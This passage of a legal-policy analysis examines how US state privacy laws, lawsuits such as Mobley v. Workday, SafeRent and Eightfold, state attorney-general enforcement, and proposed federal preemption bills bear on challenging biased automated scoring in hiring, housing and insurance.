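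American rules make pooling harder without forbidding it. In Minnesota, an agent can't make the request, so each tenant would have to write her own letter, but the tenants could still share the replies. California lets agents make access requests, though a company may ask each person to confirm her identity. Many Washington-style laws let companies refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded" or excessive. A landlord might try this against an organised campaign, but his argument would be poor if each tenant had written only once.

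Trade secrecy is a bigger problem, because the company decides what to withhold. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025 that a company that relies on trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The American privacy laws have no such step, so the tenant would have to persuade a state attorney general to investigate.

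### Hiring: Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American case about a biased tool relies on federal employment laws and California's civil rights law, not privacy law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software, and none of them hired him. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact theory proceed, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. Mobley and the plaintiffs who have joined him allege bias against Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

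The main tool in dispute, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advert and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The plaintiffs also challenge Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters.

Mobley's own evidence is a long run of rejections, some of them within hours. Thousands of people could have similar records even if the software were fair. The plaintiffs' figures for 2024 show 356 million applications through Workday and 27 million offers, so about 92% of applications failed. Someone with a 3% chance of success each time would have roughly a one-in-21 chance of a hundred straight rejections, assuming the decisions were independent.

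The plaintiffs therefore need to prove a pattern, which is nearly impossible for one applicant alone. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) says that for the age claim they must show a significant disparate impact on the group, the specific practice at issue, and a causal link between the two. Judge Lin provisionally let people over 40 join the claim together because they share the question of whether the system disadvantages them as a group, however much weight each employer gives the system's recommendations.

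At that stage, the plaintiffs needed only substantial allegations of a common policy, which they supported with declarations from four other applicants, so the order is not evidence that the software is biased. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the EEOC had backed Mobley earlier, citing guidance on AI that it later deleted.

On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin let most of the newer claims proceed too. California's civil rights law can cover applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its headquarters there, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal's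 *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)). That could help an applicant whose gap came from an illness, but not one who left work to look after children. Workday denies all the claims, saying that its tools consider only job qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

The plaintiffs asked the court in September to certify nationwide classes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday's reply of 10 November focuses on gaps in their evidence. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of them, since each employer chooses whether to switch the features on. It also points out that applicants reported the same rejection or silence from nearly 500 employers that had not enabled a challenged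 feature as from the 112 that had.

The second point is weaker evidence than it seems, because most applications fail at any employer, so we would expect rejections from both sets. A better test would be whether the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants is wider where the feature is on. But the plaintiffs may not be able to run this test. Workday says that the data it gave them contains no ages, and that their expert neither analysed age nor gave an opinion on causation.

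Workday's argument that each job needs its own inquiry is stronger. Suppose one employer shortlists 40% of applicants and another 10%, and neither treats older people differently. If 80 of 100 younger applicants apply to the first employer and 20 to the second, while the split is reversed for 100 older applicants, 34 younger people and 16 older people will make a shortlist. The combined totals would show a large gap that neither employer caused. Statisticians can avoid this by comparing applicants within each employer or job before combining the results, so the problem calls for careful analysis but does not make a common analysis impossible. Judge Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

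### Renting: Louis v. SafeRent

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment with a housing voucher that would have paid much of her rent. SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a score of 324 and recommended that the landlord decline her. She and others sued in 2022 under the Fair Housing Act and Massachusetts law, alleging that the score had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic renters who used vouchers.

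Her lawyers didn't have SafeRent's formula or its approval rates, so they based their case on the score's inputs. They argued that the score relied on credit history, which is worse on average for Black and Hispanic renters, and ignored the voucher, which makes it much more likely that the landlord will get paid. They supported this with public statistics on credit and vouchers. Their approach resembles that of the tenants' group that learns a rule and applies it to public data, except that the lawyers knew the rule only in outline.

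That was enough for the judge to let the Fair Housing Act claim against SafeRent proceed in July 2023, although the company argued that it did not make rental decisions. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the deal in November 2024. For five years, SafeRent may not score applicants with vouchers unless an independent organisation has validated the score for them. This change helps future renters who never heard of the case, which no individual correction or review could have done. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the score was biased.

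### Hidden files: the Eightfold suit

In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, another hiring software company. They argue in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, like a credit bureau, and should have to follow the same rules. They don't allege that its tool treats any group worse. CDF Labor Law's *AI Lawsuit Pushes the Boundaries of AI Litigation* (2026) contrasts the suit's focus on privacy with most AI cases, which are about bias.

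Eightfold gives each applicant a Match Score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, and employers can sort applicants by it. The plaintiffs allege that the company draws on sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub as well as the application, and infers people's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. If the FCRA applies, applicants should have received notice of the report, given permission for it and had a chance to correct it before an employer rejected them.

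Kistler and Bhaumik appear to have known of Eightfold's role from details that most people would miss. Kistler applied to PayPal through a link that contained "eightfold.ai/careers", and when Bhaumik signed in to apply for a job at Microsoft, she was taken to a website that Eightfold controlled. Bhaumik received an automated rejection for one Microsoft job two days after she applied. Neither woman knows her scores, so the complaint alleges "upon information and belief" that Eightfold ranked them.

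The advantage of this approach is that the plaintiffs don't have to prove a gap between groups. A wilful violation of the FCRA carries damages of $100 to $1,000 even if the applicant can't show that she would have got the job, and the California law the plaintiffs also rely on allows $10,000. The weakness is that Eightfold may not be a consumer reporting agency. The complaint cites supportive guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but the bureau withdrew it in May 2025. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026, arguing that it only supplies software that employers use internally to analyse information applicants have provided. By then the suit had moved from a California state court to a federal one, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*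 (2026). The dispute was still unresolved in October, judging by Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026).

The answer will also affect applicants' privacy rights. If Eightfold's reports come under the FCRA, California's privacy law will largely exempt them, and applicants will have the FCRA's rights to notice and correction. If they don't, that exemption won't apply and applicants can use the state law's rights to access and information, so Eightfold can't easily argue that neither law covers its reports.

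### Insurance suits that do not allege bias

Two lawsuits that often appear on lists of cases about biased AI allege that health insurers wrongly denied coverage, not that they treated groups unequally.

The first, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, closely matches the case of the patient in the rehabilitation hospital. It concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. The families of two deceased patients alleged that UnitedHealth used it to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides planning and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith continue.

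According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and more than 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. Of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The tool's error rate could then be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 99.98%, if every one was wrong. The reversal rate is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show how often the tool is wrong, because people who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't.

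The Cigna suit, filed in California in July 2023, concerns PxDx, a system that checks whether a procedure matches a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. ProPublica had reported that Cigna's doctors used it to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna describes PxDx as simple matching software that speeds up payment. In March 2025 the judge let legal claims under the federal employee benefits law proceed. These review times could help show that nobody reviewed a claim properly, but they don't show that patients of different races were treated differently.

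### When a state has all the data

A state attorney general can demand records on everyone who applied, so the evidence isn't limited to people who were refused. Massachusetts used this power against Earnest, a student lender, and announced a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025. The state relied on its consumer protection law and federal credit law because it has no comprehensive privacy law.

The attorney general alleged that Earnest's scoring model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company hadn't tested its models for such effects. A separate rule automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. An applicant who learned the true reason for her refusal could have spotted the immigration rule from her own file, but she would have needed data on other people to see the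 effect of the college variable. The state also alleged that Earnest's refusal notices gave inaccurate reasons, so an explanation from the company might have misled her. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing, but it agreed to test its models and report to the state.

New York City makes some group data public instead. Its Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit with selection rates or scores by sex and race. Applicants don't have to request the audit, and its figures cover people who succeeded as well as people who failed. However, the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement of the law as ineffective in December 2025. Mills reports that the city has since issued its first real fines.

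### What a privacy request would have added

No plaintiff in these private suits appears to have used a state privacy law to gather evidence, and in most of the suits doing so would not have helped much.

| Case | Notice that a tool was used | The person's data | The reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | Useful: applicants can't tell which employers switched the features on | Already available to Californians; generally not to applicants elsewhere | In California from January 2027, unless a human was sufficiently involved |
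| SafeRent | Not needed: Louis had the score | Available under the FCRA instead | No: the state has no such law, and others exempt screening reports |
| Eightfold | Useful: the web addresses were the main clue | Already available to Californians, if the FCRA does not apply | In California from January 2027, on the same condition and unless a human was sufficiently involved |
| UnitedHealth and Cigna | Useful in principle, but insurers are exempt or their patient records are | Available under HIPAA instead | No, because of the same exemptions |
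| Earnest | Not needed: the state investigated | Not needed, and most privacy laws exempt loan files | Not needed: the state obtained the models |

The Workday case is the clearest missed opportunity to use access requests. California's access right has covered job applicants since January 2023, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that it covers inferences a company makes about a person. A Californian who applied to 20 employers could have asked each one for her file. A reply that contained "Candidate Skills Match: low" would have been direct evidence that the software scored her, which Workday argues most of the 15,000 lack. She would have had to ask the employers rather than Workday, which probably acts as their processor, and some employers might already have deleted the file.

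Experts cited in Claims Journal say there have been few lawsuits over hiring tools partly because many applicants don't know that employers use them. From January, California's notices should tell more applicants about these tools, except where an employer claims the human-involvement exemption. An applicant could still ask such an employer for her file under the ordinary access right, but unlike the Uber drivers, she could not sue to enforce that right if the employer ignored her.

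## Enforcement by state attorneys general and California's privacy agency

If an employer ignores an applicant's privacy request, the applicant has to rely on state officials to enforce it. In most states, only the attorney general can act. Colorado also lets local district attorneys bring cases. In California, the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, and the California Privacy Protection Agency can itself fine a company after a hearing. A company doesn't have to pay both for the same violation.

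ITIF compares 21 of the 23 laws, leaving out Louisiana's and Vermont's. It finds that only California's lets individuals sue, and only over data breaches. If a company's poor security exposes sensitive data, each person affected can claim $100 to $750 or their actual losses, but they can't claim anything under that law if the company ignores their opt-out from automated decisions.

Californians sue companies under older privacy statutes. *2026 privacy developments to watch* (Canter, Ponder and colleagues, 2026) describes a suit against the restaurant chain Dave & Buster's for allegedly tracking website visitors who had clicked "Reject All". But those statutes cover eavesdropping and direct marketing, so they are little help to someone who objects to an automated score.

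### Penalties and cure periods

Some states guarantee companies a cure period, which is time to fix a violation before the state may take enforcement action. The table uses ITIF's figures, except for Minnesota's cure period, which comes from the Minnesota Attorney General.

| State | Maximum penalty per violation | Cure period |
|---|---|---|
| California | $2,500, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional or involves children's data (before inflation adjustments) | At the enforcer's discretion since January 2023 |
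| Colorado | $20,000 | No longer guaranteed since January 2025 |
| Connecticut | $5,000 | No longer guaranteed since 31 December 2024 |
| Minnesota | $7,500 | No longer guaranteed since 31 January 2026 |
| Texas | $7,500 | 30 days, guaranteed |
| Virginia | $7,500 | 30 days, guaranteed |

The total penalty depends on how officials count violations. A landlord who ignores 40 opt-outs could owe up to $300,000 in Minnesota and $800,000 in Colorado if each counts as one violation. In a California case against the vehicle maker Polaris, the privacy agency counted at least five violations for each affected website visit because trackers passed the visitor's data to several companies, according to *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026). If a biased tool scored 1,000 renters, a regulator could argue that each score was a separate violation, though the landlord would say that he made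 one mistake in choosing the tool.

ITIF favours guaranteed cure periods because they let well-meaning companies correct mistakes and leave regulators free to pursue the others. That makes sense for a broken opt-out link, which a company can repair for later visitors, but less sense for a one-time decision. Suppose a Virginia landlord scores a renter who had opted out, and refuses him. After the attorney general sends a notice, the landlord can delete the score, promise not to do it again and pay nothing, even though another tenant already has the apartment. A landlord who expects a warning before any penalty also has little reason to set up an opt-out in advance.

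### What a complaint can achieve

Suppose a large Minnesota landlord scores applicants with its own software, so the state's privacy law applies, and the software counts another man's eviction filing against a renter. The renter explains the mistake and asks for a re-evaluation, but the landlord refuses. If the landlord also denies his internal appeal, the renter can complain to the Minnesota Attorney General, though as many as 150 days may have passed by then. If the landlord doesn't reply at all, the renter can complain after 45 days.

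Privacy lawyers at the Minnesota Attorney General's Office read every complaint, but the office does not represent individuals, according to its *Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act takes full effect* (2026). *State AGs and Consumer Protection*, the law firm Kelley Drye's account of a discussion with the office's lawyers, describes what they do next. They may point the person to a template letter, or forward the complaint to the company and ask for a response. If the problem looks systemic, they may send the company a letter that identifies the provisions at issue and asks for a meeting, often within 30 days. If the company stonewalls, they may issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information before any lawsuit.

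Forwarding the complaint might be enough for this renter, because a landlord who barely read his first letter will probably pay more attention to one from the attorney general. But the renter can't make the office investigate, and he may never get a ruling on whether the landlord broke the law. Kelley Drye reports that the office gives priority to restitution and court orders. Restitution works best for losses with a clear dollar amount, such as a $50 application fee, and any penalty goes to the state. The renter also can't see the landlord's risk assessment, even if the office obtains it.

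California's law has no internal appeal, so the job applicant could complain directly to the privacy agency. If she swears to her complaint, the agency must tell her in writing what it plans to do, if anything. She could ask a court to review the agency's decision, but the court would intervene only if the agency had abused its discretion.

### What states have enforced so far

As of early December 2026, no state appears to have announced a case enforcing the profiling opt-out or the right to contest. Minnesota announced its first action under its privacy law on 19 November, but that case concerned opt-outs from data sales and targeted advertising (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison reaches $150,000 settlement with Polaris* (2026)). Connecticut's right to contest has been in force for only five months, and companies don't have to comply with California's rules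 on automated decisions until January 2027.

Regulators may have raised profiling in private. Hudson Cook's *California Privacy Protection Agency Heralds a New Era of Privacy Enforcement* reports that the California agency had hundreds of open investigations in September 2025, some of them still unknown to the companies involved. Texas has come closest to a public case about profiling. In January 2025 it sued the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity, alleging that they secretly collected drivers' location data through phone apps and sold it to insurers, which used it to set prices or refuse coverage. But the state's announcement focused on the lack of notice and consent, not on drivers' right to opt out of profiling.

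California has the longest enforcement record. By May 2026, its attorney general and privacy agency had brought a dozen cases under the state's main privacy law, starting with the cosmetics retailer Sephora in 2022, according to *Enforcement Update* (Macko, 2026). The agency had brought roughly a dozen more against data brokers under the Delete Act, which requires brokers to register with the state and delete people's data on request.

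The attorney general's settlement with the ride-hailing company Lyft, announced on 29 October 2026, is typical. The California Attorney General's Office's *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview* (2026) alleges that Lyft's app gave people no way to opt out of the sale of their data. Lyft agreed to pay $1.8 million, add an opt-out to the app and tell Californians about it. According to Law360's *Calif. AG Hits Lyft With $1.8M Fine For Opt-Out 'Barrier'*, the state had called Lyft's existing opt-out process "cumbersome" and a "barrier". The case did not concern how Lyft's software assigns rides or pays drivers.

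The agency's decision against Tractor Supply, a chain of farm and garden shops, comes closer to hiring. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.35 million, then the agency's largest fine (Bloomberg Government's *Tractor Supply Pays Record Fine to California Privacy Agency* (2025)). Among other violations, the agency alleged that the company had failed to tell job applicants about their privacy rights and how to use them (WilmerHale's *California Privacy Protection Agency Issues Largest Monetary Penalty to Date* (2025)). The company had to email its staff and applicants about its updated privacy notice (McDermott's *California continues privacy enforcement streak*).

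Barnes & Thornburg's *California Privacy Protection Agency Levies Record $1.35 Million Fine* (2025) describes the fine as the agency's first decision on notices to applicants and employees, and traces it to a single consumer complaint. The decision is encouraging for a woman with a career gap who is applying for jobs, because it shows that the agency will enforce applicants' rights and that one person's complaint can start a case. But the agency only had to show that a notice was missing, and did not have to find out how any hiring software ranked people.

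Most of the other recent cases concern advertising and data sales:

- **Polaris:** The company paid $910,986 to California and $150,000 to Minnesota after a joint investigation. When one visitor clicked "Decline All", the click itself sent data to Meta.
- **FedEx:** The company agreed in November 2026 to pay California nearly $3 million for allegedly sharing website visitors' data with advertisers without notice or an opt-out (Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*).
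- **An Iowa data broker:** It settled with the California agency in August over claims that it demanded unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out (Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker*).

Part of this record will also apply to automated decisions. Polaris told people it would cancel their opt-out if they didn't answer a verification email within ten days, and the agency treated each unnecessary verification as a violation. California's new rules also let people opt out of automated decisions without verifying their identity, so a landlord who sent a similar email would run a considerable risk of enforcement.

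### Complaints, staff and priorities

The California agency received 12,546 complaints between July 2023 and March 2026, up from 8,265 by early September 2025 (California Privacy Protection Agency's *Enforcement Update* (2025)), or about 147 a week over the last seven months. Macko lists only the three most common and three least common subjects. Deletion is the most common, and correction, the right that the renter with the mistaken filing needs most, is among the least common.

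Minnesota's attorney general's office received more than 200 complaints in the first six months of the state's privacy law, many of them about deletion. If one in a hundred concerned profiling, the office would have had about two such complaints. Its lawyers told Kelley Drye that complaints often come from a dedicated group of people who like to test companies' procedures. The office sent dozens of warning letters, most often to retailers, then to data brokers, and less often to technology companies, insurers and non-profits.

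Both enforcers are small. Minnesota's privacy unit has six lawyers and one investigator. California's agency has a budget of about $19.7 million for the year to June 2027 (Chitambira, 2026, *Administrative & Budget Update*), or roughly 50 cents per resident. The budget adds nine positions to the 53 in Chitambira's February *Administrative & Budget Update*. The agency's technologists, including computer scientists with doctorates, trace data flows and look for violations. Michael Macko, its head of enforcement, told the board that staffing limits how many cases the agency can run at once and leads to "a lot of hard decisions", according to a meeting transcript (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2026).

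Their stated priorities reflect the cases they have brought. Macko named opt-out rights and data brokers, and Minnesota's lawyers named browser opt-out signals and sensitive data. Canter and colleagues report that the California attorney general's seven areas of focus for 2026 include opt-outs, correction and risk assessments. Enforcement reports from Connecticut and Oregon emphasise consumer rights, privacy notices and children's data. In August, US Senator Ron Wyden asked several state regulators to work together against companies that ignore opt-outs from data sales (Law360's *Wyden Presses States To Tackle Data Privacy Law Evasion*).

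An audit by the California agency could reach automated decisions sooner. The agency's new audits division has started with gig platforms, which manage work by algorithm, according to *CPPA Board to Weigh Data Broker Fee Adjustments*, a blog post by the software vendor Captain Compliance. The audit concerns the privacy law in general, but if it continues into 2027, the auditors could also check the new notices and opt-outs.

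### Why are there no profiling cases?

Nobody has enforced the right to contest, largely because its start dates are recent. Virginia's opt-out has been in force since January 2023 and Colorado's since July 2023, so recent start dates don't explain the lack of opt-out cases. Cure periods may partly explain the lack of public cases, since a company that fixed a violation after receiving a letter would usually stay out of the news.

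The exemptions probably matter more, because in most states they exclude most screening reports, loan files, patient records and job applications from the privacy law. The companies an attorney general could still pursue under that law, such as a large landlord that wrote its own scoring program, may be few and hard to find.

Violations are also much harder to detect in automated decisions than in advertising. A technologist can visit a website, click "Decline All" and record what the browser sends, but nobody outside can see the score a landlord uses. *New Minnesota law creates stronger privacy protections for residents* (2025), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, acknowledges that profiling "is often invisible to individuals". An office that relies partly on complaints will receive few about decisions that people don't know a tool made.

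Small staffs make this worse but can't fully explain it, because the same staffs have brought many cases about advertising. Regulators with few staff have to choose among cases, and ease of proof helps explain which ones they bring. One of Minnesota's lawyers called the privacy law "nice and clear" because it raises simple questions, such as whether a company answered a request. A claim that a tool discriminates is more complicated and takes longer to prove.

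A state that finds a biased tool may also have a better law to use than its privacy law. Minnesota's general consumer protection statutes allow penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, more than three times the maximum under its privacy law, and they don't have the privacy law's list of exemptions. Massachusetts won its settlement with the lender Earnest without a comprehensive privacy law. The lack of profiling cases therefore suggests that the profiling rights have so far added little to what attorneys general could already do, but it doesn't show that states are ignoring biased tools.

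California is the most likely place for this to change. Companies must follow its notice rules for automated tools starting in January, and the agency already learned how to check for missing notices in the Tractor Supply case. Its first cases about automated decisions may well concern notices and broken opt-out forms, with bias cases coming later, if at all.

### Should people be able to sue?

The Washington Privacy Act failed largely over whether individuals could sue to enforce it. In 2020 the state senate passed a version that only the attorney general could enforce. The house amended it to let individuals sue under the state's consumer protection law, and the two chambers could not agree. Supporters of private suits thought one office could never police every company, while opponents feared many class actions. In 2021 house members proposed a compromise letting people sue for a court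 order but not for damages, which also failed. Most states that copied the bill followed the senate in letting only the attorney general enforce it.

The first argument for a private right of action is that regulators have small staffs. A regulator with seven people has to ignore most individual complaints, including valid ones. Drew Liebert, a member of the California agency's board, said that because consumers can't sue, they are "really depending upon our agency". Private suits also don't depend on who wins the next election for attorney general, which matters when states disagree about disparate impact.

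ITIF argues that private suits would duplicate the state's work and "open the floodgates" to baseless claims, so companies would spend money on lawyers instead of better products, and some might withhold useful services.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect people's fingerprints or face scans. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless, plus legal fees. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that people can sue without showing any further harm.

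Facebook users in Illinois sued under state law in 2015 over software that recognised faces in photos. The company settled for $650 million, and about 1.6 million people received roughly $400 each. Texas has had a similar law since at least 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it. The state brought no case until 2022, when it sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, after Facebook had already shut the feature down. Texas won $1.4 billion, more than twice the Illinois settlement, but only the Illinois users received payments directly.

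Lawsuits under Illinois's biometric privacy act also support the warnings about cost. Many concerned fingerprint scanners that workers clocked in with, and there was no sign that anyone had misused the data. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a company could be liable for every scan. The burger chain White Castle estimated that it might owe $17 billion to 9,500 workers, or about $1.8 million each. A company facing a figure like that may settle even if the case against it is weak. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to a single recovery, which would cut White Castle's maximum to $47.5 million. Sony never sold its face-recognising robot dog in Illinois.

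The floodgates argument is therefore partly right, but it is mainly an argument against large fixed damages for each violation. If plaintiffs could recover neither fixed damages nor legal fees, few lawyers would take a case over a $50 application fee, and a right to sue would rarely be used.

Copying the Illinois model for automated decisions would also give lawyers good reason to pursue faulty notices over biased tools, because a missing sentence is easier to prove than a disparate impact. A landlord that left one required item out of its notice to 10,000 applicants could owe $10 million, at $1,000 per applicant, even if its tool was fair. Another landlord using a biased tool would owe nothing under the notice rules if its notices were compliant.

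A narrower right to sue would avoid most of these problems. People could sue a company that refused a valid request, and a court could order the company to comply and pay their legal fees, but could not award fixed damages. The renter with the mistaken filing could force the landlord to re-evaluate him, though probably not in time for the apartment he wanted. The woman with the career gap would gain less, because an order to explain her ranking would not reveal how the software ranked anyone else.

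## Federal and constitutional challenges to the state laws

A right to sue, like the other rights over automated decisions, would last only as long as the state law that creates it. Congress could preempt that law, a court could strike it down, or federal officials could pressure the state legislature into weakening it.

### The bill that would replace state privacy laws

The main threat in Congress to the state laws is the SECURE Data Act, which Representative John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced on 21 April 2026. Section 15 of the bill would stop states from keeping or enforcing any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act*, 2026). Those provisions cover access, correction, deletion, opt-outs, sensitive data and data brokers, so very little of a comprehensive privacy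 law would survive. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, expects the clause to displace data-broker registries too, and possibly some industry-specific laws (*SECURE Data Act*).

It is hard to know which state laws the federal bill's phrase "relates to" would preempt. The Supreme Court has read the same words broadly in a federal law on employee benefits, but it warned in 1995 that, taken literally, they would have no limit. The bill would probably preempt Colorado's SB 26-189, because it has its own section on automated decisions. State civil rights laws seem less likely to be preempted. Although the federal bill has a clause on discrimination, a court would hesitate to conclude that Congress had overridden state fair housing laws in a data bill that doesn't mention them.

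The bill's own profiling opt-out is much narrower than Colorado's. It covers only decisions to deny someone a healthcare service, a rental home or an employment opportunity, and only if the company makes them with "no human review, involvement, oversight, or intervention". A landlord could probably avoid it by having a clerk click "refuse" on every low score, which would not be enough in Colorado. The opt-out does not cover lending, insurance or education. The bill lists employment but excludes anyone acting in an employment context from its definition of "consumer", the same mismatch as in Virginia. The woman with the career gap would therefore lose the privacy rights that California gives applicants, and the bill's opt-out would not cover her.

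The renter would lose the right to learn the reasons for a decision or have it reconsidered, since the bill includes neither right. He could still correct his data, and a landlord would have to tell him in advance about a fully automated decision. *SECURE Data Act*, a memo by the law firm Wiley, notes that the bill also omits the risk assessments that many states require. The bill's ban on discriminatory data use refers only to federal law, so a privacy regulator could no longer use such a ban against a tool that breaks a state's disparate-impact rule.

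Some companies could be covered by neither the federal bill nor state privacy laws. Langworthy Watch's *SECURE Data Act* (2026), a page by a local watchdog site that quotes the bill at length, gives the main threshold as data on more than 200,000 consumers and revenue of at least $25 million. A landlord with data on 50,000 people is covered by Connecticut's law now but would fall well short of that threshold. Section 15 does not limit preemption to the companies that the bill regulates, so Connecticut's law could stop applying to the landlord even though the bill doesn't cover him.

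The bill had a committee hearing in June, and the legislative tracker LegiScan showed no further action by the end of August (*US HB8413*, 2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026), so a Republican bill without a right to sue is less likely to pass in this form.

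### Bills aimed at AI developers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The preemption would apply to laws about how companies develop AI, but states could still regulate how companies use it, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). A landlord who scores applicants with AI is using it, so the opt-out and the right to contest should survive.

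The distinction is not clear-cut. The draft would also displace part of California's AB 1008, a 2024 amendment to the state's privacy law which specifies that personal information can exist inside an AI system. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could preempt several state laws that put duties on developers. SB 26-189 contains such a duty. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it requires a developer to give the companies that use its tool documentation of the tool's limitations, the categories of its training data and how a human should review its output. If that duty were preempted, the landlord would still have to explain his decision, but he might know less about the score he used.

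In July the same two representatives turned part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act. According to a summary by the bill tracker BillTrack50, it would preempt new state duties on developers concerning risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but preserve state consumer protection. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on the most advanced models that would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that the senators had published no text, so the bill's scope is unclear.

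| Proposal | Would it displace state privacy laws? | Would it displace state AI laws? | Does it have its own profiling right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECURE Data Act (introduced April 2026) | Yes, almost entirely | Yes, where they relate to its provisions; probably SB 26-189 | Yes, for certain denials with no human involvement |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Mostly no, apart from part of AB 1008 | For three years, if they govern how companies develop AI | Apparently not |
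| FRONTIER Act (introduced July 2026) | Apparently not | Certain duties on developers | Apparently not |
| Senate draft (under negotiation in September 2026) | Unclear | Yes, but the extent is unclear | Unclear |

### One national rule or a federal floor?

Supporters of preemption mainly argue that complying with separate state laws is expensive. A company with customers across the country has to follow 23 privacy laws with different thresholds, deadlines and definitions. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce told the June hearing that small businesses were struggling with the differences, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). The Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act could reduce compliance costs and improve consistency* says that the bill mostly follows a structure businesses already know, except in California. Backers of the AI bills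 also worry about competition with China.

A national law would also help residents of the twenty-nine states that have not enacted a general opt-out from profiling, even if the federal right were narrow.

Opponents want a federal floor that states can exceed. The digital rights group EFF points out that Congress took this approach in HIPAA and several other privacy statutes. Hawaii's consumer protection office objects that a federal ceiling would limit the legislature's ability to respond to new technologies (Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026)). Testifying for EPIC, Fitzgerald argues more fundamentally that the bill, like most of the state laws, leaves individuals to protect themselves and puts too few duties on companies (*Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (2026)).

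The cost of complying with different state laws is a good argument for a uniform rule, but it doesn't show that the rule should be weak. If Congress made Minnesota's right to contest automated decisions national, companies would still have only one law to follow. Congress could also standardise deadlines and request forms, where differences cost money and protect hardly anyone, while letting states add rights.

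The strongest argument for a federal floor seems to be that these laws have often needed fixing. Connecticut's legislature dropped its "solely automated" limit in 2025. The SECURE Data Act would put a similar limit into federal law, and only Congress could then remove it. Congress has failed for years to pass any general privacy law, so a mistake in one could last a long time.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

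In April 2026 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general in federal court over the 2024 AI act that SB 26-189 later replaced. xAI argued that by requiring it to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" and disclose risks, the act compelled it to speak and to build the state's views on discrimination into its model's answers. It also argued that the act regulated business outside Colorado and was too vague to follow.

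The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side later that month, arguing that the act violated equal protection. The act counted unequal results as discrimination but exempted tools used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department contended that these provisions required some discrimination and permitted more.

The attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcement, and the court turned the agreement into an order without deciding who was right. Under the terms Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, the attorney general may not enforce the 2024 act or open an investigation under it. The same applies to "any legislation replacing or amending" the act in that session, which includes SB 26-189. The order bars enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a new motion from xAI for a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on enforcement while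 the case continues. xAI had until 11 June to file the motion.

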